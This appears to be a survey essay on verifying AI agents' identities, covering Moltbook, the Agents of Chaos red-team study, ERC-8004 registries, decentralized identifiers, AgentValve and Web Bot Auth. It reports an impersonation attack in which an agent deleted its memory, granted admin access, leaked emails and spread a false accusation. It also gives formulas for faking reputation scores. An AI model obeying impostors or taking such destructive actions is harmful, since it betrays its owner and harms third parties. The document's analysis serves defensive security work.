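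Other researchers have objected to treating irregular timing as a sign of a human. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting shows automation, but points out that an agent may post off schedule because another user mentioned it, it retried a failed request, or its owner's laptop was off. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data, counting comments as well as posts. By its measure, 99 were irregular, yet their median intervals were under four minutes. The busiest took 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do by hand.

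Li's 15.3% is therefore a fair estimate of how many frequent posters kept to a schedule, but the 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of how many had a human behind them. Even a regular schedule doesn't show that the agent chose its own words, since an owner can schedule prompts. Some later work leaves the question open. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, did not check that the accounts it studied were non-human and limits its conclusions to text that looks like an agent's.

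Timing is better at exposing coordination. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, about 32% of those in the initial sample and nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one operator, though their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean several operators. Most of these comments came two days after the site had replaced every key. New keys lock out people who stole the old ones, but an operator who floods the site from its own accounts can reconnect them.

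### What Moltbook changed, and who owns it now

In February Moltbook added a test to keep humans out. A post stays hidden until the account solves a maths problem written in garbled text, faster than a person normally could. A later copy of the instruction file, hosted by LM Studio, includes this test and requires owners to confirm an email address before they claim an agent. But a person can have a script send the problem to a model and then post their own words, so solving it shows only that the poster had access to a model.

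Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), and still owns it. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the site's "always-on directory" of agents. In an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*, the Meta executive Vishal Shah called it "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". By the site's own count in June, only about one in fourteen registered agents was verified and linked to a human owner. The link was only to an X account and an email address, and one person can have several of each.

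Moltbook's new owner, Meta, also changed who is responsible for an agent's conduct. The January terms had made agents responsible for what they posted and their owners responsible for monitoring them. An agent has no money or legal standing, so making it responsible had little effect. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that the terms introduced in March make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Meta would still have to identify a user to enforce those terms against them.

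### When an agent has to recognise its owner

Moltbook could not verify its agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem, in which agents had to work out which human was giving them orders. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents running on OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, accounts on the chat service Discord, and text files for long-term memory. Each had an owner, who was both its operator and its principal. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

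One of the Kimi agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. When another researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number was the same and refused again.

The researcher then contacted Ash under the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name. It began preparing to shut itself down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

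A display name is as easy to change as a user-agent string, but Discord also gives each account a number that its user cannot change. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can check it against the sender's number in every channel. This takes almost no effort, but it works only on Discord and fails if someone steals the owner's account.

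After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to spread a false alarm. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a certain person was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended. Checking the sender of those emails would have correctly identified Ash, but would not have revealed that someone had impersonated Chris.

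The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, resisted a different approach. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. To check, the agents messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether Andy was still using it, and treated the reply as proof. A thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who had lost his accounts could not have regained control by writing to them.

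The study doesn't show how often such attacks work. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues aimed only to show that serious failures were possible. The study also doesn't show that Claude agents are harder to fool than Kimi agents, because the two groups faced different attacks.

Impersonation was often unnecessary, because the agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners unless a request looked obviously harmful. Ash gave a list of 124 emails to one non-owner who said he was in a hurry. Better authentication would not have prevented this, because Ash had no firm rule that only Chris could ask for the emails.

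### What a registration fee would have prevented

A fee for each new name would have made the registration count more meaningful. At $1 per account, Nagli's million accounts would have cost $1 million. The fee would also have deterred Sybil attacks that need thousands of accounts, such as inflating karma with votes.

The fee would not have stopped the four accounts that flooded the comments, which would have paid $4 in total for 131,399 comments. Raising it enough to deter them would also have kept out hobbyists. A charge of one cent per message would have cost the four accounts about $1,314. An agent posting 11 times a day, roughly the median for the accounts that Li classed as autonomous, would have paid 11 cents a day. An hourly limit on comments would have been simpler still.

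A fee would not have kept humans from posing as agents, since a person can pay it as easily as an agent's operator can. It would not have stopped the leak either, and it might have made the leaked keys more valuable, because a thief has more reason to steal a name when new ones are expensive.

A registration fee would not have protected Ash either, because the impostor only changed the display name on an existing account. If Discord charged for name changes, the fee would have to exceed what an attacker could gain by controlling Ash's email and files.

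## ERC-8004: a public registry of agents and what it costs to cheat it

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, went live on 29 January 2026, one day after Moltbook. Anyone can list an agent in these registries and almost anyone can rate it, so that agents from different organisations can look each other up before doing business. Unlike on Moltbook, every registration and rating has a fee, but the fees are so low that a false reputation costs a few cents.

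The registries run on blockchains, which are databases stored as identical copies on many independent computers. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, called gas, and nobody can erase one. A blockchain also stores programs, called smart contracts, which all these computers run the same way, so no single company can make exceptions to the rules. To take part, a person or a program needs a wallet, made up of a private key and a public address. Creating a wallet is free and requires no name, and one person can have thousands.

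### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which wallet owns it. It also holds a link to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach its services. Anyone can register an agent, but only the owner or a wallet the owner has authorised can change the entry. The owner can also transfer the entry to someone else. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the entry also gets the reputation built up under the seller.

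The reputation registry stores ratings, each consisting of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures (such as "uptime") and an optional link to further details, such as proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from wallets the owner has authorised, but any other wallet may rate the agent, even without having dealt with it. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn.

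The validation registry records checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and points it to the inputs and outputs of a job, and only that validator may record the verdict. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft of the standard, lists several ways to check the work. A validator could repeat the job with its own money at stake, verify a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, or rely on secure hardware. Nobody had put this registry into service on the main blockchains by May 2026, so a stranger could judge an agent only by its ratings.

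The rule against rating one's own agent only checks wallet addresses, so an owner can get around it by creating a second wallet, funding it to cover the fees, and rating the agent from there.

### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. Fees are much lower on BSC and Base than on Ethereum.

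| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that wrote ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
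| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the roughly 173,000 registered agents, only about 12,000 had a file in the required format that declared at least one service. More than half of the Ethereum entries had no file. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BSC, shared the description "multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the total at more than 550,000 across blockchain-based AI markets by October 2026. On this evidence, that total is no better a guide to the number of working agents than Moltbook's total was.

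A wallet that registers thousands of agents is not necessarily cheating. An account associated with the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Counting agents by the wallet that registered them would attribute all 6,975 to one party.

Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. Their ratings may still be accurate, because labels such as "reachable" and "liveness" record only whether an agent responds, which a monitoring program can check without buying anything. But nothing in the registry shows whether a check actually took place.

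The numbers are also hard to compare because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Some ratings labelled "review" run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries record revenue. If an agent has ratings of 80 and 90 and a revenue entry of 1,600, the plain average of the three is 590.

### The price of a false score

Suppose that an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to move the average to τ. One more rating of *v*\* changes the average to (*nm* + *v*\*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives the rating that the attacker needs:

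*v*\* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The contract accepts any rating between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so a single rating can always outweigh all of an agent's others. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Anyone who reads the scores can prevent this by ignoring ratings outside a sensible range. The attacker then has to submit several ratings at the highest permitted value, *v*max. After *k* of them the average is (*nm* + *k*·*v*max)/(*n* + *k*). This reaches τ once *k*(*v*max − τ) is at least *n*(τ − *m*), so the number needed, rounded up, is

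*k* = ⌈*n*(τ − *m*)/(*v*max − τ)⌉.

If an agent has four ratings that average 70 out of 100 and a market requires an average of 90, an attacker needs 4 × 20/10 = 8 false perfect ratings to qualify the agent. At the median fee, these cost about two cents on Base and 44 cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needs only one perfect rating to reach 90, because most agents have so few ratings.

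Damaging a competitor is also cheap. If the scale starts at 0, then by the same reasoning 171 ratings of zero would lower the most-rated agent's score from 99.9 to below 90, for about 46 cents at Base's fees. The rule against rating oneself does not prevent this attack.

An agent that takes a new name to escape a bad record pays only about 14 cents more to add fifty perfect ratings. Customers had also entrusted little money to most agents. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the average one $16.74. Seventy cents is 259 times the cost of a false rating, but it is too little to attract many thieves. The low price of cheating will matter more if people start to rely on these scores for larger purchases.

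### Whether the flagged reviewers are Sybils

A new wallet cannot pay fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to whoever first funded it, and treated wallets with a common source as one candidate Sybil group. If wallet A funded B, and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. The rule also applies across blockchains, so if one wallet funds a reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base, both reviewers belong to the same group.

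The test would wrongly group strangers who withdraw cryptocurrency to new wallets from the same exchange wallet, which an exchange usually uses for many customers. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders because contracts often serve many unrelated users, but exchanges mostly pay out from ordinary wallets, and neither the paper nor its appendices mention exchanges. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the proportion of reviewers who share a source of funds with other reviewers.

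On BSC, the reviewers' behaviour is good evidence that the test found real coordination rather than unconnected customers of an exchange. One group of 20 wallets wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all those on BSC, and 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70. The wallets rated only 312 agents, and each wallet rated each agent it reviewed about eight times on average. They submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours.

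The evidence from Ethereum is weaker. The published figures imply that flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three ratings each and the others about eleven. Either ordinary people who used the same exchange or an attacker who limits each wallet to a few ratings could produce that pattern. But there are also signs of manipulation. In one group, nine wallets rated the same three agents about three times each, and 89% of their ratings were a perfect 100. Among agents rated by both kinds of reviewer, the flagged reviewers raised the score by a median of 11 points. The increase was almost 16 points for agents that declared a service, which are the ones a customer might choose.

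On Base, the flagged ratings barely changed the median score. They also covered almost every rated agent, including 98.5% of those without a registration file, which have nothing to sell. Someone trying to promote an agent would have no reason to rate the others. The pattern looks more like the work of a program that rates every entry it finds, and labels such as "trustscore" and "contractrisk" would fit an automated rating service. Such a service may be honest, but if it uses many wallets, it still looks like many independent reviewers.

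Flagged reviewers also wrote 713 of the 770 ratings on Base that came with proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these proofs are worth little, since the reviewer can write anything in that field. But 669 of the 770 ratings cite real payments, almost all into the escrow account of a single marketplace, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings do too. Operators may have been buying from their own agents to make the ratings look genuine, or the marketplace may fund its users' wallets and the test wrongly flagged its real customers as Sybils.

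The test also misses some Sybils. On Base, one party used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then stopped transacting. The main test excludes contracts as funders, so Xiong and colleagues found this group by looking up who had called the contract. An attacker could presumably also avoid the test by withdrawing money from several exchanges.

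### What the designers intended, and six proposed changes

ERC-8004 was never meant to use a plain average of all ratings as an agent's reputation. In the first draft, *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote that scoring would "likely occur off-chain", in services outside the blockchain. The later draft from Ethereum acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate reputations, and says the protocol's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format so that other services could work out which reviewers deserve trust. In the version now in use, the contract's function for averaging ratings requires the caller to list the reviewers to include.

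This is a fair answer to the single-rating attack. If a shop counts ratings only from twenty reviewers it already knows, a stranger's ratings have no effect. But the shop then has to find twenty reviewers it can trust, and the registry was meant to help parties that don't know each other. Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected services for judging reviewers do not yet exist, and that outside scorers still depend on ratings that anyone can fake. They mention one project, Helixa, that ignores the plain average and calculates its own score.

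Both drafts also required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, but the version in use does not. The requirement would have stopped strangers from attacking a competitor's score, though a dishonest agent could still have authorised its own Sybils.

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

1. Define one test for whether a registered agent is live, and leave those that fail it out of search results.
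2. Give every label a unit and a permitted range, and have the contract enforce the range.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed average, and limit the influence of each reviewer. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.
4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
5. Make a score more expensive to change when more money depends on it, for example by requiring reviewers to put up a stake.
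6. Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on rating oneself to the owner's whole group.

The first two would make the registry more useful at little cost to honest users. A median on its own protects against a few extreme values, but not against an attacker who can add many ratings at almost no cost. In the earlier example, if all four honest ratings are 70, five false ratings of 100 raise the median to 100, whereas it takes eight to raise the average to 90.

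Proof of payment makes a false rating cost more, but an operator who buys from its own agent gets most of the money back. The last recommendation comes closest to solving the problem because it limits the influence of each party rather than each wallet. If it identifies parties by their source of funds, however, all the customers of a large exchange could count as a single reviewer. Using verified identities would avoid this but require someone to verify them.

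### Identifiers that agents control

AgentDID and the ABCD framework both propose giving agents verifiable identities using decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. A DID is a name that its holder creates from a pair of keys, without a central registrar. Anyone can look it up and get a document containing the holder's current public key. Only someone with an authorised private key can change the document, so the holder can replace a key and keep the name.

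DIDs usually come with verifiable credentials, which are statements about the holder signed by an issuer. An issuer might state that an agent may book flights up to a certain price. To present the credential, the agent signs it together with a random number the verifier has just chosen, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse the message.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the agent's current state. A credential may have been correct when it was issued last month, but the agent's workload, memory and abilities may have changed since. A "controller" creates the agent's keys and registers its DID on a blockchain, and an issuer signs its credentials. Before two agents do business, one checks the other's credentials and then sends it a challenge, which it must answer with evidence of its current state. This is meant to catch agents that misrepresent their abilities. Xu and colleagues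 cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could win tasks by exaggerating in its Agent Card, without impersonating anyone.

In tests on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum, delays lasted seconds and gas would have cost less than a dollar. Such a delay hardly matters before a large purchase, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that calls hundreds of unfamiliar services to answer one question.

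AgentDID treats each DID as one agent and assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs. This makes it hard to impersonate another agent but does not limit how many agents one controller may have. Someone could register a thousand agents, obtain truthful credentials for all of them and have them rate each other. To prevent this, an issuer would have to check that no two agents belonged to the same party, which is the role of Douceur's central authority.

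The ABCD framework, which Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, ties an identity to more than a key. The letters stand for its four layers:

- an algorithmic fingerprint, which includes a hash of the agent's model
- a behavioural fingerprint, based on measurements of how the agent performs over time
- a cryptographic identity, which is a DID
- a delegation, in which a human principal authorises the agent for a limited time and accepts responsibility for its actions

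The first two layers are meant to reveal when an operator has replaced the model behind a name, which a DID alone cannot do. A verifier compares the agent's behaviour with what the declared model should produce, and a mismatch suggests a swap. Ramil and colleagues do not require secure hardware, so that the framework can work on ordinary machines. The verifier therefore depends on this comparison to notice that an operator is running a different model from the one whose hash it published, and a malicious model that behaves normally until a large payment arrives might go undetected.

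Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost. A thousand copies of one agent have the same model and should behave alike, so only their keys and delegations distinguish them. The framework assigns responsibility to the human principal but leaves identifying humans to existing systems, which may be an ordinary web login or another DID. An attacker who can create several of these can appear as many principals. The framework also provides for collateral, which would make a large number of agents expensive to maintain, though honest operators would bear the expense too.

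### Limiting the loss instead of counting the parties

AgentValve limits how much money honest participants can lose in total to dishonest ones, without trying to find out which identities belong to the same party. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea from Bazaar, an earlier system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

Participants form a network in which each link has a capacity, the amount of money for which one participant trusts another. Suppose a customer's agent wants to pay a shop $100 but has never dealt with it. The agent trusts a reseller for up to $150, and the reseller trusts the shop for up to $120. AgentValve allows the payment because both links have enough capacity. The money goes directly to the shop, and a smart contract reserves $100 of capacity on each link so that no other payment can use it.

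If the agent gives positive feedback, the contract releases the reserved capacity and creates a direct link worth $100 from the agent to the shop. If the agent reports that the shop cheated, both links permanently lose the reserved capacity. If the agent gives neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, the contract releases the capacity without creating a new link.

Every route from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller crosses a link from an honest participant to a dishonest one. If all such links add up to $20, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. An attacker can create 10,000 identities that trust each other for millions without raising that limit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 Sybils, and the amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simpler policies, which counted positive ratings or the volume of successful trade, it grew in proportion to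 the number of Sybils. That growth was inevitable because those policies accept whatever Sybils report about each other, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the proof.

The result is consistent with Douceur's because AgentValve never establishes how many parties there are. But whoever sets up the network must choose a group of participants, called TrustRoots, and the guarantee assumes they are honest. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of capacity from a TrustRoot. A thief who pays $10 to join can initially take only $10, so stealing it and returning under a new name gains nothing. Honest newcomers can start with a small fee and earn more capacity from satisfied customers.

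An established seller can still build up $5,000 of capacity honestly and then steal $5,000. The limit also covers only the amount at risk at any one time, not total losses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract releases the capacity and the seller can cheat them again. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but tie up honest participants' capacity for longer.

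Dishonest buyers can also do damage by falsely reporting that honest sellers cheated them, which destroys the capacity along the route. To gain the capacity they need, they first have to buy something from an honest participant and leave positive feedback. AgentValve also limits the length of routes. With a limit of ten links, each dollar the attackers spend can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest participants. The attackers may recover some of that dollar, because a refund does not cancel the capacity that the purchase created.

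For honest users, the simplest AgentValve payment, over one direct link, uses about three times as much gas as an ordinary transfer of digital money. Zhang and colleagues put its cost at 4 to 21 cents at the prices of the time. A payment over a single route of eight links uses about eight times as much gas as an ordinary transfer. The researchers expect most payments to be the cheaper, direct kind, because in 87% of the transfers in their Ethereum data, the sender had already paid the same recipient before.

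A more serious drawback is that AgentValve refuses honest payments when trust is scarce. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from real Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. With limits of ten links per route and eight routes per payment, AgentValve accepted 50. It refused 44 because the network did not have enough capacity between buyer and seller by any route, and the other six because of the limits. With a single route of at most two links, it accepted only 13. In an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six outgoing links each, it accepted all 100 under the looser limits. AgentValve may therefore work well in a busy market, but it would have refused about half of the honest payments in the sparse market of 2026.

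## Web Bot Auth: signed requests from agents to websites

ERC-8004 is useful only to parties willing to consult a blockchain. An ordinary shop has to judge a visiting agent by the request it receives, and for decades the main clues to the sender were the user-agent string and the internet address. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a digital signature that lets a shop recognise an operator it has dealt with before, even if the two have made no prior arrangement.

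### Why names and addresses are not enough

Any program can send any user-agent string, and even honest operators have a reason not to use a distinctive one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on the Chromium browser may need to send Chromium's string so that pages display properly. Other operators use a browser's string to get past a block. According to *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare documented in 2025 that Perplexity used the string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac after websites had blocked its declared crawler.

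Internet addresses are harder to fake, but they often identify the wrong party. An operator that rents cloud servers shares their addresses with other tenants, and the cloud company reassigns them over time. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) considers a list of approved addresses out of date within a week. An operator can buy its own addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from their previous owner. A secret password works between a few partners, but an agent that may visit any website cannot arrange one with every site.

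The volume of traffic makes the problem worse. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites Cloudflare serves is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. That share includes search crawlers and other software that identifies itself honestly, so it doesn't measure impersonation.

### One signed request

Suppose that the shopping agent's operator owns the domain agent.example and the shop is at shop.example. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its domain. The agent then requests the page for some running shoes, as follows (with the long values cut short):

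```
GET /running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796126400;
                 expires=1796126460;
                 keyid="poqkLG...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5...:
```

The last three headers are the ones that Web Bot Auth adds.

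| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | the domain where the operator publishes its public keys |
| `"@authority"` | the signature covers the shop's domain name, so it is useless at other shops |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | the signature also covers the operator's domain, so nobody can swap in another |
| `created`, `expires` | the period of validity in seconds since 1970, here one minute from noon UTC on 1 December 2026 |
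| `keyid` | a hash of the public key that the shop should use |
| `tag` | a label that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `Signature` | the signature itself, σ |

Meunier and Major require all of these, except that an agent may cover the full address of the page instead of the shop's domain name. Before sending the request, the agent writes out the covered values and the contents of `Signature-Input` as a short text. This text is the message *m*, which the agent signs with the operator's private key. The shop then checks the request:

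1. It reads the operator's domain from `Signature-Agent` and fetches the key directory, a short file of public keys, from the fixed location on that domain.
2. It picks the key whose hash matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds *m* from the request that it actually received and runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ).
4. It checks the tag and the expiry time.
5. It keeps a copy of the keys in a cache, so that the agent's next request needs no fetch.

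Anyone can write agent.example in a header. The name becomes credible when the shop fetches the keys over HTTPS, because an outside authority has certified that the server belongs to agent.example. Web Bot Auth therefore needs no new authority, but it does depend on the organisations that already register domains and certify websites, much as the systems Douceur described depended on whoever assigned internet addresses.

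The shop has to record which domain each key came from. Suppose a scraper publishes a key on its own domain and the shop caches it. The scraper then sends a request that names agent.example but is signed with the scraper's key. If the shop looks up keys by `keyid` alone, it finds the scraper's key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to agent.example. The operator of agent.example cannot detect this because the shop does not contact its directory.

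### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The signature in the example covers the shop's domain but not the page. Anyone who sees the request during the minute it is valid can attach the same three headers to a request for any other page of the shop, or to an order, and the check will succeed. HTTPS hides the headers from most outsiders, but a proxy between the agent and the shop may see them. The operator can limit this reuse by having the agent also sign the page's path and the type of request.

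The details of an order, such as one pair in size 42, usually travel in the body of the request. The signature covers the body only if the agent adds a hash of it and signs that too. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests only read pages.

They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo explains that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. A site could prevent reuse by rejecting repeated one-time numbers, but it would have to remember every number until it expires and share the list among its servers. None of the verifiers observed in Singh's *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (2026) rejected repeated numbers.

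Stealing a private key is more serious than copying a signature, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can easily replace a key by publishing the new one beside the old one, switching over, and then removing the old one. Sites still recognise the operator because they identify it by its address, not its key.

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The sample directory in the draft by Meunier and Major lets sites keep their copy for a day. If an operator removes a stolen key just after a shop fetches the directory, the shop could go on accepting the thief's requests for nearly 24 hours. Singh recommends that sites keep copies of directories serving many operators for only minutes, and uses five minutes by default. A busy site would then fetch the directory up to 288 times a day instead of once, though most of the replies could just confirm that nothing has changed.

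Meunier and Major also tell sites to keep their cached keys when a directory is unreachable, because an outage would otherwise lock an honest operator out everywhere. But a thief who can knock the directory offline may keep a stolen key working for longer.

### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, both sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental, and advises sites to use signatures as a supplement to address checks. Rijo also lists the web companies Vercel and Shopify and the login company Stytch as supporting the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have built protocols for agent payments on the same signatures.

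Cloudflare checks signatures across its whole network, so its customers don't have to. Other sites can run the checks themselves with free add-ons for the Apache and Caddy web servers.

The protocol is not yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in October 2025, and the group adopted the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google on 1 September 2026. The draft lapses on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

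Companies put the protocol into use long before the working group adopted it, and their software isn't always compatible. In July 2026, Singh reported that at least one major verifier accepted only an older format of the `Signature-Agent` header. The current draft requires agents to send a newer format, so an operator that follows the draft will fail that verifier's check unless the verifier has since changed.

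### What it costs the operator and the site

The operator needs a domain, a server for the key directory, and software that signs each request. For OpenAI this is a trivial expense. It is harder for a hobbyist whose agent runs on a laptop at home and who may not have a website at all. Singh compares three ways to publish keys:

| | Operator runs its own directory | Hosting platform signs for the agent | Shared directory |
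|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the private key | operator | platform | operator |
| Work for the operator | high | none | low |
| Agent keeps its identity if it moves to another host | yes | no | yes |
| Whom the site can hold accountable | operator | platform | the directory, and the operator through it |

Singh runs a shared directory, so has an interest in the third option, but the difficulty for small operators is real. At least one widely used verification programme treats all the keys in a shared directory as belonging to one party, so one badly behaved tenant can ruin the reputation of the rest. Singh's main remedy is to give each tenant a separate subdomain, such as alice.directory.example.

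Subdomains also make identity resets almost free, because the owner of one domain can create any number of them and the draft's rules count each as a separate identity. Meunier and Major say that nothing stops an agent from abandoning its address and setting up another, and that the protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A site could treat all the subdomains of one domain as a single party, but it would then punish every tenant of a shared directory for one tenant's misconduct. Xiong and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they grouped blockchain wallets by their source of funds.

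Each check takes the site a little computing time, and the first request from an unfamiliar operator also has to wait while the site fetches the key directory. Fetching the directory carries some risk because a stranger has chosen the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the site's own network, or of a server that sends an enormous file or never finishes replying. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size and duration of the fetch and blocking private addresses. A company such as Cloudflare can take these precautions once for all its customers and share the fetched keys among them. A site can also check one signature and then give the agent a temporary token for its next requests, which is faster, but an attacker could steal the token.

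### Applying for approval

A valid signature identifies the operator's address but doesn't oblige any site to let the agent in. On sites that use Cloudflare, an agent has a better chance if it is in the company's directory of approved bots and agents, which operators must apply to join. Lee's *The age of agents* distinguishes the directory's verified bots, which usually work for their operators, as search crawlers do, from its signed agents. A signed agent generally follows end users' instructions, and the platform it runs on signs its requests. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

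To qualify as a verified bot, a bot must identify itself accurately and securely, do only what its operator has declared, and not behave abusively. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) describes a new dashboard section where operators can track and edit their applications and declare how their bots use content. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, applicants must also meet a minimum traffic volume, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive until their traffic resumes, so a hobbyist's rarely used agent would have trouble qualifying on its own.

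Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically, but access now depends on a bot's category, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.

However, the application process makes it harder to reset an identity. An operator can create a new subdomain in seconds, but it then has to apply again and build up enough traffic to qualify. These requirements resemble the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, and they apply to honest newcomers too.

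*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format that operators may eventually use to describe their agents. The format is a card that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. As with A2A's Agent Cards, operators write the contents themselves.

### What a signature leaves open

The signature doesn't identify the person behind the agent. ChatGPT agent serves many customers under one identity, and Amazon's service signs with its own key, although Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. If one customer uses a shared agent to test stolen credit cards, the shop can't block that customer without blocking everyone else who uses the agent. Cloudflare gives the example of honest users who only want to order pizza but are blocked along with an attacker on the same platform.

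Giving each customer a separate key would solve this but make it easy for sites to track people. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify individuals, and their protocol doesn't cover user authentication.

It doesn't cover delegation either. In one example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by another company, and both sign the request. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice had approved a purchase.

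A valid signature also does not show that an agent will behave well. An operator can sign every request and still overload a site, and a hijacked agent's signatures remain valid.

The largest gap in Web Bot Auth is that it can't identify agents that don't sign their requests. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a site learns nothing from a missing one. The sender may be a person, an old program or an agent that is hiding. An operator gains from signing only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. A speaker at an IETF meeting in 2025 described agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation and said they would need special treatment to succeed. But signing also makes an agent easier to block. A signature would have given Amazon a more reliable way to block Perplexity's Assistant than the user-agent string that Perplexity declined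 to send.

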